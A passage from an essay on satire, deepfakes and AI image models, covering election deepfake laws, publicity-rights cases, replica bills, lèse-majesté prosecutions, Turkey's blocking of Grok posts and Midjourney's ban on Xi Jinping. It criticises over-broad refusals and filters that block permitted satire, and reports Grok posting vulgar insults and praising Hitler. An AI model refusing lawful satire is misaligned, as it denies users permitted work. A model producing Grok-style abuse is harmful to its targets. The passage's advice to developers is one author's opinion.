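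Reason's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* reproduces much of Judge Park's opinion. Park objected that the law punished a mere risk of harm, whereas defamation and fraud usually require actual harm. Hawaii's own expert agreed that teaching people to spot deepfakes works, and objected mainly that it costs more than a ban. Park replied by citing Supreme Court precedent that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The Babylon Bee's expert argued that written falsehoods can also be convincing and spread quickly, so those features do not by themselves justify a special rule for video, a point that should interest AI developers too.

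Montana exempted satire from its election deepfake law without defining the term or requiring a label. In 2026 Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent mailers with AI-made images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Bartel said the images were a comment on voting records. Montana's attorney general thought the mailers were clearly satire, but the law's opponents could point to three complaints about them, some from sitting legislators. In August the state's election regulator decided that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). A federal judge, Susan Watters, still ruled for Bartel's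 committee in September, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

The mailers are a harder case for a model than the Harris video. A candidate might really hold a pride flag, so a voter cannot tell from the picture that it is a metaphor. A satire exemption is little help when the people applying it cannot agree on whether an image is satire.

New Mexico's law, which requires disclaimers on political advertisements containing deceptive AI-made media, also faces a lawsuit, filed in August 2026.

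### The European rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not hamper people's enjoyment of the work. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU gave providers of existing systems more time to meet a separate duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form.

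A satirical film might satisfy the rule with a line in its closing credits, which would avoid most of Mendez's objections to California's label. The word "evidently" is harder to apply, because Kohls's video was evidently satirical to someone who read the title and listened to the end, but less so to someone who heard one sentence of it in Musk's feed.

Article 50 applies regardless of the target's status, but in practice it may do little to protect private people. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers", the group that has to disclose. Kohls would probably be covered if he worked in Europe, because he relies on his audience for a living, while a man who fakes a video of his neighbour to amuse his friends probably would not.

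### Labels instead of removal

Platforms can choose to label posts even if no law requires it. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions about users' posts, recommended labels in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). In 2022 Biden had put an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, where she showed him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. A Facebook user looped the footage so that he seemed to touch her breast repeatedly, and called him a paedophile in the caption.

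The Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave the Biden video up. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that made people appear to say things they hadn't said, and this video used simple editing to change what Biden appeared to do. The Board also thought the alteration was obvious. But it called the rule incoherent, because viewers can be misled about what someone did as easily as about what they said, whether or not the video was made with AI. It advised Meta to cover both actions and speech, and to label altered media instead of removing it when it broke no other rule. Meta said in April 2024 that it would move to labels.

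*Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) concerned a user's image that put the faces of Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, on a poster for the comedy film "Dumb and Dumber". The poster shows the two heroes pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta mistakenly removed the image under a rule against derogatory sexualised images, then restored it after the Board raised the case. The Board treated the removal as an example of Meta enforcing its rules too strictly against political satire.

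Nobody could have thought that Harris and Walz had posed for the picture, so Meta would have left it up if its reviewers had been testing for deception. They were applying a rule about sexual humiliation, which the picture superficially matched. When an image model's filters make the same mistake, there is no post to restore and usually no board to complain to. Wrongly labelling a joke also does less harm than wrongly removing it, because people can still see the joke.

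### A cartoon and a lifelike fake

A cartoon of Harris as a puppet on strings would make the same accusation as Kohls's video, which has her call herself one. However unfair the cartoon was, it wouldn't leave anyone with a false belief about what she said. The only remaining objection would be to the insult, which the Falwell rule protects. The video's words are absurd but its voice is convincing, so whether it deceives people depends on how much of it they hear and whether the title is still attached.

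A leader's fame helps people spot the exaggeration in a written joke, but it makes a cloned voice more deceptive, because millions of people know how she sounds and her public speeches give an AI system plenty to copy. A clone of a private person's voice would convince far fewer people, but they would include his family and employer, and journalists would be unlikely to report that the recording is fake.

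A developer therefore has reason to consider a request's target and its realism separately. A company can avoid judging realism by banning political deepfakes altogether, as OpenAI has done, but this blocks videos like Kohls's along with the robocalls. A less drastic approach is to let the model depict any politician in an obviously drawn style and be stricter with anything that looks or sounds like a recording. For those requests, the model should consider whether a few seconds of the result, seen without a caption, would fool a stranger. If so, it could make the scene more absurd, build in a label or offer a cartoon instead.

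## Rights over a person's likeness: from the Three Stooges to digital replicas

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control the use, mainly commercial, of their name, face or voice. Unlike California's election laws, which restricted fakes that could mislead voters, it applies even when nobody is misled. Courts already enforce this version of the consent rule for merchandise and advertising, and legislators now want to extend it to AI imitations of anyone.

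### Why the famous have the most to claim

Judge Tacha (1996), in *Cardtoons, L.C., v. Major League Baseball Players Association*, imagined a fruit company that wants Madonna to advertise its bananas. Madonna refuses, so the company puts up a billboard with her picture and truthfully says that she has never eaten its bananas. She couldn't sue for false endorsement, and a libel claim would need a false statement of fact. But she could sue under the right of publicity, because the company used her name and face to sell fruit.

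The right of publicity got its name in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum makers over a baseball player's picture. The court said that many actors and ballplayers, "far from having their feelings bruised" by seeing their faces everywhere, would feel deprived if the payments stopped. A neighbour whose face turns up on a mug may be much more upset than a film star would be, but he has lost almost no money, and Tacha wrote that publicity rights protect against financial loss, not mental anguish.

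The right of publicity gives famous people more to claim than private people because their faces help sell things. Libel law, under *Gertz*, gives them less protection than private people.

### The Three Stooges on a T-shirt

The artist Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a slapstick trio, without permission from Comedy III, which owned the rights to the dead comedians' act. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc* (Mosk, 2001), California's Supreme Court unanimously upheld a judgment that he owed the company the $75,000 he had made from the sales and $150,000 in legal fees.

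Justice Stanley Mosk accepted that the First Amendment covers drawings, even on T-shirts and even for profit. He also saw that celebrities might use publicity rights to suppress unflattering comment that libel law makes them tolerate. His solution, adapted from copyright law, was to ask whether the artist had transformed the likeness. The artist wins if the celebrity's face is one of the "raw materials" of an original work, but loses if it is "the very sum and substance" of the work.

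Judges applying the test compare how much of the work is literal imitation with how much the artist added. They ignore the work's quality, so a vulgar lampoon is treated the same as a subtle one. In close cases they can also ask whether the work sells mainly because its subject is famous. There is generally no claim if it sells mainly for other reasons, and even if fame is the main reason, the artist can still win by having transformed the likeness.

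Mosk found Saderup's drawing highly skilled but not transformative, because it was a conventional portrait. He contrasted it with Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley, which he read as an ironic comment on how celebrity dehumanises people. I doubt many T-shirt buyers could apply that distinction.

Saderup objected that the test would protect insulting pictures but not respectful ones. Mosk replied that the court was deciding who should profit from conventional portraits and had no preference between the two. Saderup's description was still roughly right, and the test favors satirists. Fans do not buy a parody instead of a portrait, so mockery takes little from the celebrity's market.

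Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the California Supreme Court applied the same test to comic-book villains based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. The court found that DC had transformed the musicians' likenesses enough by turning them into half-worm creatures.

### Three pictures from an image model

Suppose the user who wanted a limerick about her president now wants to sell T-shirts. Her first design is an AI caricature of him as an enormous baby, asleep in a crib shaped like his desk. The picture is mostly distortion and joke, so it should easily pass Mosk's test. But the model's role raises a new doubt, because Mosk expected an artist to contribute something recognisably "his own". The user can point to the crib as her contribution if she thought of it, but she has much less to point to if she typed only "funny caricature of the president".

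The second design is a lifelike AI portrait of the president in a suit, looking at the camera. It is similar to Saderup's drawing but took less labour, and it would probably fail too. The seller might still be exempt, since the statute in Saderup's case did not require consent for use in a political campaign. A campaign shirt could therefore be lawful even if the same shirt sold in a souvenir shop is not.

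If the lifelike picture instead shows the president asleep at a funeral he never attended, the invented scene counts as a creative addition, so the picture is more likely to pass the transformation test than the plain portrait. The test is therefore a poor substitute for the deception rule, because it can protect a fake that misleads people and penalise a portrait that misleads nobody.

The third design is a caricature of a neighbour. It passes for the same reason as the president's caricature, and Mosk's additional question would also count against the neighbour, because nobody buys the shirt for his fame. Mosk left open whether even a celebrity could stop copies that nobody sells, such as a picture the user only sends to her friends. The neighbour would have to rely on libel or privacy law. A developer that based its rules only on the right of publicity would give classmates almost no protection,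 although it would protect singers from unlicensed posters.

### Parody baseball cards

The players' union in *Cardtoons* wanted a right to stop caricatures as well as portraits. Cardtoons had designed 130 trading cards, most of which made fun of baseball players. One showed "Treasury Bonds", recognisably the highly paid Barry Bonds, with a 24-carat gold bat. On another, "Egotisticky Henderson" accepted an award from himself at his own fan club's banquet. The union earned over 70 per cent of its licensing revenue from ordinary trading cards. It sent warning letters to Cardtoons and its printer, and the printer refused to go ahead without a court ruling.

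Tacha, writing for a federal appeals court, found that the cards infringed Oklahoma's publicity statute, which had no exception for parody. She then weighed the players' interest directly against free speech and ruled against the players. Their salaries averaged over $1 million a year, so parody cards were unlikely to deter anyone from a career in baseball. Mosk later endorsed the result under his own test.

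The union's director of licensing testified that it would never license a parody that poked fun at the players. Requiring consent for satire therefore comes close to banning it, because the targets decide whether to consent. Tacha added that licensing would be perverse even if a good-humoured player agreed to it, since he would earn money from the behaviour that deserved the mockery.

Saderup and Cardtoons both sold pictures for their own sake, but using a caricature to advertise another product is riskier. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show Wheel of Fortune, sued Samsung over an advertisement in which a costumed robot parodied her, and another federal appeals court let her claim proceed. Tacha disagreed with that decision, but she also said the case before her was different because White's concerned an advertisement. So when a model is asked to caricature a singer, the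 purpose of the picture can matter more than how rude it is.

### The replica laws

Newer laws and bills protect people whether or not their faces have commercial value. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names and faces. In summer 2025 the Danish government published a draft amendment to the country's copyright law that would protect against realistic digital imitations.

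The NO FAKES Act has surfaced in the U.S. Congress four times since 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the current version on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The committee's text is in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

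| | Whom it protects | When the toolmaker is liable | What the satire exception covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Everyone | If the tool's main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission | Comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects the use |
| NO FAKES Act | Everyone, living or dead | If the tool is designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose | Use "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" |
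| Danish draft | Everyone, with a separate right for performers | Never; it applies to whoever makes the imitation public | Caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, and criticism of power or society, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers others' rights or interests |

The Senate bill applies only to "highly realistic" computer-generated replicas, so a limerick or a cartoon would never need its satire exception. A company that sold a voice cloner built to imitate one singer without her permission would be liable. A company with a general-purpose model, such as an image model that can imitate anybody, would generally not be liable unless it marketed the model for making unauthorised copies of particular people. Users who knowingly publish an unauthorised replica could be liable whichever tool they used.

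Tennessee's exception adds little, because the First Amendment would protect those uses anyway. The words "bona fide" and "public interest" in the Senate bill again raise the question of whether a work has to make a serious point to count as satire, which divided the judges over Mühl's painting. They may also make the target's status relevant again. A judge can easily find a public interest in mocking a president's record, but will struggle to find one in mocking a neighbour's table manners. Everyone would have the same right over their likeness, but the exception would work much like the public-role rule. The Danish draft comes closer to the power rule because it explicitly mentions criticism of power.

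The Senate bill's satire exception does not cover replicas that show sexually explicit conduct, whoever the target is. A photorealistic AI version of Mühl's collage would fall outside the exception even if judges agreed it was satire.

### An eighth grader and a president

Senator Chris Coons, who introduced the bill, said in a statement on Rep. Salazar's official website that everyone deserves this protection, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington".

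The bill would be a real improvement for the eighth grader, because she would not have to show that her face had commercial value. Her parents could sue a classmate who knowingly published a realistic fake of her, and if they won they would recover at least $5,000 plus legal fees. They could also have the fake taken off a platform without going to court. But the bill covers only replicas made available to the public, so it may not cover a fake shared in a private group chat. The rules on toolmakers would probably help Swift more than the eighth grader, because few companies would build a product to imitate one particular schoolgirl.

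A president would have the same rights, and could use them against satirists. Kohls's fake advertisement, for example, is probably a digital replica because it uses a cloned voice. Under the Senate bill, Harris could notify X that she had not authorised the video and believed in good faith that the satire exception did not apply. To keep its protection from liability, X would have to remove the video as soon as practicable and remove matching copies that users uploaded later.

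Kohls could object, but he would have to sign his objection in front of a notary and make his case under penalty of perjury. X could then choose to restore the video, but not for at least 14 days. If Harris had got the video removed in the last two weeks of the campaign, it would have stayed down until the election even if Kohls was right.

X would have little reason to resist. The bill limits damages for a platform that reasonably believed something was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was satire. Section 230, which blocked California's platform law, would not protect X, because the bill would be classed as an intellectual property law and Section 230 does not affect such laws. A politician could also use a subpoena to identify an anonymous satirist, and a court clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order.

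The bill also treats labels very differently from California's law and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Under the bill, a notice that a replica is unauthorised or AI-made would not be a defence. Kohls's use of the word "parody" might still help him as evidence that the video was satire.

The sponsors have tried to answer the free speech objection. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, presents the procedure for objecting as a new safeguard for speech. The bill also sets a penalty of at least $25,000 per notice for anyone who knowingly misrepresents a replica's status in a takedown notice. Failing to consider the satire exception in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. This is better than nothing, but a penalty that could ruin the eighth grader's family would be a minor expense for a presidential campaign.

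Coons is right that private people would gain something they mostly lack now. But leaders already have press offices and lawyers, and would be better placed to use the takedown procedure. Congress could reduce that danger, without weakening the eighth grader's protection, if it required officeholders to get a court order before a platform removes a replica that comments on their public conduct.

A developer can make the same distinction without waiting for Congress. It could require consent before its model produces a lifelike imitation of a private person, while giving leaders no veto over jokes about how they govern. An opt-out list like OpenAI's gives leaders that veto if it covers satire.

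## Laws against insulting rulers: Grok in Turkey and Midjourney's ban on Xi Jinping

A leader on an opt-out list can stop one company's model from drawing him, and in some countries he can also have the person who asked for the drawing sent to prison. Lèse-majesté laws make it a crime to insult a monarch, and several republics protect their presidents in the same way. These laws give the most protection to the most powerful person in the country, which is the opposite of the American treatment of public figures.

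Laws against insulting rulers can affect an AI model even if its developer is based in another country. A court can order the company to block what the model has produced, as a Turkish court did with Grok in 2025. A company can also restrict its model without a court order, as Midjourney did with its ban on Xi Jinping. Some models cite lèse-majesté law when they refuse requests, as Meta's Oversight Board found in a 2026 test.

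### Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia

Thailand's law is the harshest of the three compared here, and Turkey's has led to by far the most convictions. The Thai figures below come from *The unsayable* (2026), a report by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups. The Cambodian figures come from the US-ASEAN Business Council, and the Turkish figures from Turkey's Justice Ministry.

| | Whom it protects | Prison term | Enforcement |
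|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, section 112 | King, queen, heir and regent | 3 to 15 years | At least 461 people prosecuted and 199 sentenced to prison, May 2014 to July 2026 |
| Turkey, Article 299 | President | 1 to 4 years | 12,881 convictions, 2014 to 2020 |
| Cambodia, Article 437 bis | King | 1 to 5 years, plus a fine of about $500 to $2,500 | More than 15 cases and seven convictions by 2022 |

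The Thai sentencing range applies to each offence, so sentences add up. Arnon Nampa, a human rights lawyer who called for reform of the monarchy, has been sentenced to more than 31 years over 11 convictions, and the longest sentence in FIDH's records is 50 years. Courts refused 126 of 139 bail applications in 2025, including appeals against earlier refusals, and 12 people were in detention awaiting trial or appeal in July 2026. Being elected to parliament offers little protection. In November 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Rukchanok Srinork, an opposition lawmaker, over social media posts but cut her sentence to three years, according to Associated Press' *Thai court upholds royal defamation conviction for opposition lawmaker* (2026).

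In 2021 a Thai man named Atthasit posted on his Facebook page a drawing of a man eating a map of Thailand. Prosecutors said that his posts targeted King Vajiralongkorn and the king's late father. According to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Satire 112* (2026), a post on an advocacy blog, Atthasit at first told the police that he had not been referring to the monarchy. He later pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to six years for insulting the monarchy and for computer crimes, then halved the term because of his plea. A model instructed not to insult the king would have to guess whom a Thai prosecutor might recognise in an unflattering figure, and if it guessed cautiously, it would refuse to draw many cartoons.

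Turkish prosecutors bring many cases under Article 299, even though they need the justice minister's permission to do so. In July 2026 a court jailed the comedian Deniz Göktaş to await trial on charges of insulting Erdoğan and religious values. His stand-up routine, which called Erdoğan a "dictator", had drawn about 9.5 million views on YouTube, according to the Associated Press's *Turkish comedian sent to jail to await trial* (2026). Göktaş told prosecutors that his approach was satirical.

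Cambodia adopted its law against insulting the king only in 2018, and the first conviction suggests that such a law can also be useful to a prime minister. A court gave Ban Somphy, a 70-year-old barber and former opposition official, a one-year sentence, partly suspended, for sharing a Facebook post. The post included a picture of the prime minister, Hun Sen, and a video of villagers angry about flooding, according to *Cambodia’s First Lèse Majesté Conviction* (2018) by LICADHO, a Cambodian human rights group. Amnesty International (2018) described the post as criticism of Hun Sen and a "fake king" over a dam project. The king played little part in public affairs, and Hun Sen had almost absolute control of politics.

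In July 2024 a Cambodian court sentenced ten members of the environmental group Mother Nature Cambodia to six years each for conspiring against the state, and gave three of them another two years for insulting the king (ABC News, *Ten Cambodian environmental activists receive prison sentences of 6-8 years each*). Five of the ten were still in prison in March 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to release them while they appealed (Mongabay, *Cambodia's Supreme Court denies release of five imprisoned environmental activists*, 2026).

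### Why states say they need such laws

Governments mostly defend these laws by appealing to dignity. Cambodia's government said in 2018 that it needed its law against insulting the king to protect his honour and reputation, according to Associated Press' *Cambodian Cabinet endorses law outlawing insulting king* (2018). Turkey's government says its law protects the dignity of the president's office. Thai governments have compared section 112 to the libel law that protects ordinary people, reasoning that a king who stands above politics cannot properly sue his subjects or argue with them.

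The Thai argument is the most interesting because it resembles Justice Powell's point in *Gertz* that private people deserve more protection when they have less opportunity to reply. It does not work for an elected president, who can answer his critics whenever he likes. Even for a king, it would justify only an ordinary libel case brought by a government lawyer on his behalf. It would not justify Thailand's three-year minimum sentence for insulting the king, when the maximum for ordinary criminal defamation there is two years.

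Section 112 also covers threats, which any country would punish regardless of the target. But FIDH classifies every documented case between November 2020 and July 2026 as an exercise of free expression, and more than half concerned something the defendant said online.

### The human rights answer

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Thailand, Turkey, Cambodia and Germany have all ratified. In 2011 the Committee interpreted the treaty's free speech article in General Comment 34. It accepted in paragraph 38 that public figures have rights too, but said that insulting one is not enough to justify a penalty. It also said that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws by name, and said that laws should not punish speech more severely "solely on the basis of the identity of the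 person" it attacks.

That last part bars a state from protecting a president's reputation more than a private person's, but does not stop it from protecting the president's less, as American libel law does. General comments do not bind states in the way the treaty does, which is one reason governments have been able to ignore this one.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments do bind Turkey, reached a similar conclusion about a caricature. On Facebook, Vedat Şorli had shared a cartoon of Barack Obama kissing Erdoğan, who wears a dress and asks his "husband" to put Syria in his name. He had also shared photographs of Erdoğan and a former prime minister with hostile comments. He spent about two months in detention, and a Turkish court gave him a suspended sentence of 11 months and 20 days.

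In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled that Turkey had violated Şorli's freedom of expression. It held that a state's interest in protecting its head of state's reputation cannot justify giving that person special protection against criticism. Because the problem lay in Article 299 itself, the court also told Turkey to bring the article into line with the European Convention on Human Rights. Turkey still enforces it, including against Göktaş. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner has reminded Turkey that officials should be more tolerant of criticism and that vaguely worded insult laws are incompatible with democratic standards.

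The same court had already rejected the argument that a monarch deserves special protection from criticism. A Spanish court had sentenced Arnaldo Otegi, a Basque separatist politician, to a year in prison for calling the king of Spain the man in charge of torturers. In *Otegi Mondragon v. Spain* (2011), the European judges ruled for Otegi, reasoning that a king's neutral position in politics does not shield him from criticism of how he represents the state.

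### Germany's two insult laws

Until its repeal at the start of 2018, section 103 of Germany's criminal code set a penalty of up to three years in prison for insulting a foreign head of state. In March 2016, Jan Böhmermann read an obscene poem about Erdoğan on television and presented it as an example of what German law does not allow. Erdoğan wanted him prosecuted, which under section 103 required the German government's permission. Chancellor Angela Merkel gave it while promising to abolish the section. Prosecutors dropped the case that October.

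Erdoğan had more success under the law that protects everyone. A Hamburg court banned Böhmermann from repeating most of the poem, mainly the sexual lines, but allowed the lines about how Erdoğan treats minorities. Repealing a ruler's special protection therefore still leaves him with the protection everyone else has.

Germany kept section 188, which protects people in German political life. Since 2021 it has allowed up to three years in prison, instead of the usual maximum of two, for a public insult that relates to the target's public role and could make their public work considerably harder. In 2024 police searched the home of a Bavarian pensioner who had shared a mock shampoo advertisement calling the economy minister, Robert Habeck, an idiot. The advertisement was much milder than Hustler's Campari parody. A Facebook user has since been fined for calling Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz",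 roughly "Lying Fritz".

The fine revived demands to change the law. In June 2026 the justice ministers of the German states concluded that the harsher penalties for insulting top politicians should be abolished (ntv, *Justizminister wollen Paragrafen zu Politikerbeleidigungen eindampfen*, 2026). The ministers would keep the harsher penalties for insults to local politicians (Koedel, *Justizminister wollen Paragraf zur Politikerbeleidigung einschränken*, 2026). That month nearly every party favoured abolishing the section, but the Social Democrats were blocking the change (MOZ, *Beleidigung von Politikern*). The decision belongs to the federal parliament, the Bundestag.

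The ministers' compromise makes more sense than the law they want to change. A village councillor has no press office and may give up her seat after months of abuse, but a chancellor won't resign because someone called him Lügenfritz. The compromise would still conflict with General Comment 34, because the penalty would depend on who the target was. But it would at least move the extra protection from powerful politicians to weaker ones, as the power rule recommends.

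### What the Ankara court blocked

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X can mention it in a post, and it replies in public from its own account. Its answers are therefore posts that a court can block one by one, unlike a private conversation with ChatGPT.

In early July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions. The Turkish news site bianet, which published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, describes a temporary change that removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics. Its report at the time linked Grok's behaviour to a new system prompt, announced on 6 July, which reportedly allowed politically incorrect content as long as Grok gave arguments for it. Turkish users then asked Grok about political and religious figures and got vulgar replies about Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the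 republic.

The Ankara chief prosecutor's office opened a case on its own initiative and asked a court to ban access to Grok. The court agreed, but nobody carried out the ban. In a separate ruling on 9 July, an Ankara criminal judge blocked 50 posts from Grok's X account. X deleted some of them and hid the others from users in Turkey, where Grok itself continued to work. The minister responsible for communications, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*.

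The criminal investigation relied on laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. The order blocking the posts was based instead on Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which lets judges block content on grounds such as protecting national security or public order. İFÖD's *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651* explains that judges are supposed to block only the offending address, and may block a whole site only if a narrower block is technically impossible or would not work. That may be why the order against 50 posts took effect while the general ban did not. Grok was so deeply built into X that it was unclear whether anyone could block the chatbot without blocking the platform.

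It is hard to see how swearing at a president threatens national security, but officials use Article 8/A anyway. İFÖD, a Turkish free speech association, says they moved their complaints to Article 8/A after the Constitutional Court annulled another article of the same law, which they had used to protect their reputations. Judges issued 179 decisions under Article 8/A in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The Constitutional Court has said the article applies only to obvious violations that clearly threaten public order, but İFÖD found that judges had not applied this test in any of the 1,388 decisions they issued from 2020 to 2025.

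### Profanity, satire and what came next

The news reports describe the blocked posts as profanity. UNB's *Turkish court bans Elon Musk’s AI chatbot grok over offensive content* cites the pro-government television channel A Haber as reporting that Grok made vulgar remarks about Erdoğan and his late mother. None of the reports identifies any of the 50 posts as satire, but they don't reproduce the posts, so a few may have been satirical.

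The limerick about the vain president has a line about him selling his mother for applause, which exaggerates a fault that voters can see in how he governs. An obscenity about a politician's dead mother doesn't criticise anything he has done. A developer could reasonably let its model write the limerick and discourage it from swearing at politicians' relatives. Article 299 is a poor guide to that distinction, since Göktaş went to jail over a comedy routine and Şorli over a cartoon.

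Grok's case is also unusual because its replies go straight onto a public platform under its own name, whereas a user who asks a model for a limerick decides whether to show it to anyone. Gönenç Gürkaynak, one of X's lawyers in Turkey, wrote that he had never imagined Grok might face prosecution and have to defend itself, according to Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content*. A developer has good reason to be stricter about what its model posts in public than about what it drafts for a user.

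In September 2025 another court order, again under Article 8/A, blocked Grok's entire X account, but X had still not enforced it by August 2026. Turkish courts have also blocked at least 12 other Grok posts in four cases, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). Those posts concerned allegations about officials and politicians, not insults. Four of them were about a claim that a deputy minister's relative had got a civil service job without taking the required exam. The courts blocked those four in February 2025, before the July order that Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* and others reported as the first against Grok.

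Some of those allegations may be false, and a wrongly accused official should be able to get a correction. But a public order law does not require anyone to show that a claim is false. The July order would be easier to defend if courts had used the article only against obscenities.

It is unclear whether the Turkish order changed what Grok says outside Turkey. xAI announced that week that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, but it was also facing an international outcry because Grok had praised Hitler.

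### Midjourney and Xi Jinping

Midjourney, a San Francisco company, makes a model that turns text into images. In 2022 it blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, but users could still depict Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and other leaders. The rule became widely known the next year, when the Washington Post reported it. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* describes a test in which the site asked for a photorealistic portrait of Biden surrounded by Disney characters and got one. When it put Xi's name into the same request, it got a message that the phrase "President Xi" was banned.

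Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had defended the rule in posts on the chat service Discord. He wrote that political satire was taboo in China and that making it with Midjourney would at some point endanger people's use of the service there. He thought satire of Chinese politics by "random people" on Midjourney added very little, and he concluded that access for people in China "is more important than your ability to generate satire".

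Holz's argument for the ban is better than it sounds. A joke picture of Xi that someone in Ohio makes for a few friends probably doesn't help anyone in China, while an image tool could be useful to many people there. If the Chinese government would punish the service for what foreigners make with it, blocking the pictures only for users in China would not be enough to keep the tool available there.

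Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, replied in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’*. She was suspicious of a defence of censorship that suited Midjourney's business. She pointed out that people in China may want to mock Xi themselves. In late 2022, protesters in cities across the country held up blank sheets of paper to represent everything they were not allowed to say. Holz was counting Chinese people's access to the tool as a benefit without asking what they would use it for.

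McLaughlin's argument about incentives is harder to answer. If a company exempts a ruler from ridicule worldwide because his government is repressive and his market is large, other governments learn that repression works. She wondered whether satire of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, would be next. Holz weighed some jokes against access to one tool, but he left out how his decision would affect other leaders' demands.

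His claim about access was also weak. At the time, people used Midjourney through Discord, which the Chinese government already blocked, so the ban on Xi's image could protect access only for people who were getting around the censors.

In March 2024 Midjourney began blocking images of Biden and Donald Trump ahead of that year's US election. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes Holz telling users, "I don't really care about political speech," and reports that he did not want to spend all his time policing it. A few weeks earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had tried to make election disinformation with several popular image generators. It succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts overall and 65 per cent with Midjourney, producing pictures such as Biden in a hospital bed and Trump in a jail cell.

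The 2024 block had a much better justification than the ban on Xi, because it was meant to keep voters from being fooled and it applied to both candidates. But it was just as broad. When Nover's publication, GZERO, asked for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, it got an error message. A rule aimed only at deceptive images would have allowed a cartoon of the two men as squabbling toddlers.

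By then Midjourney's terms of service also prohibited using it to make images for political campaigns or to influence an election. Users can learn little from such terms about which leaders they can depict. In 2023 Holz refused to publish the list of restricted words, so users had to type a leader's name to find out whether it was on the list.

### A court order and a company's choice

Midjourney's rule stopped more people from joking than the Turkish order did, even though the order came from a court with a poor record on free speech and the rule came from a private company that American law leaves free to make its own choices. After the order, a user in Ohio could still ask Grok for a poem about Erdoğan and read the 50 posts that X had hidden only in Turkey. The same user could not get a picture of Xi from Midjourney, although no law in Ohio protects Xi from caricature.

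The court also had to identify the posts it objected to. Turkish users still have reason to complain about the process. İFÖD's *Digital Lockdown* (2026) reports that X quickly hides accounts when the authorities tell it to but does not forward the decisions to the people affected. Midjourney's ban involved no such decision for users to request.

Individuals, however, risk more from an insult law than from a company's ban. Someone who can't get a picture from Midjourney can draw it or use another tool, whereas Göktaş went to jail. A company that operates in a country with an insult law therefore has reason to consider its users' safety as well as their freedom.

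These cases show two versions of the local-law rule. The Turkish order roughly followed the user's location, apart from the posts that X deleted for everyone. Midjourney in effect applied the norms of the target's country to users everywhere. This is much worse, because it lets the rulers who tolerate the least mockery restrict satire in other countries. For example, a model could mock the king of Spain more freely than the king of Thailand, even for a user who lives in neither country.

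In 2020 the video-call company Zoom shut down online memorials for the Tiananmen Square massacre that users in Hong Kong and the United States had organised. After criticism, it announced that Chinese law would no longer determine its policies outside mainland China. AI developers can likewise limit a court-ordered restriction to one country by putting it in a filter or system prompt for users there. If they train it into the model instead, it will affect users everywhere.

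If no authority has ordered a developer to block satire of a ruler, the developer can protect users by warning them of the legal risk instead of refusing. If someone in Bangkok asks for a cartoon of the king, the model can tell her that publishing it could bring 3 to 15 years in prison, and let her decide whether she still wants it.

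## OpenAI's image rules: from blocking public figures to an opt-out list

Midjourney's chief executive chose which leaders his users could not draw. OpenAI avoided that choice in its early image models by blocking public figures in general, and in March 2025 it began letting public figures opt out instead. This is a weak version of the consent rule, because the model will draw any public figure who has not opted out.

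### Stand-ins for presidents

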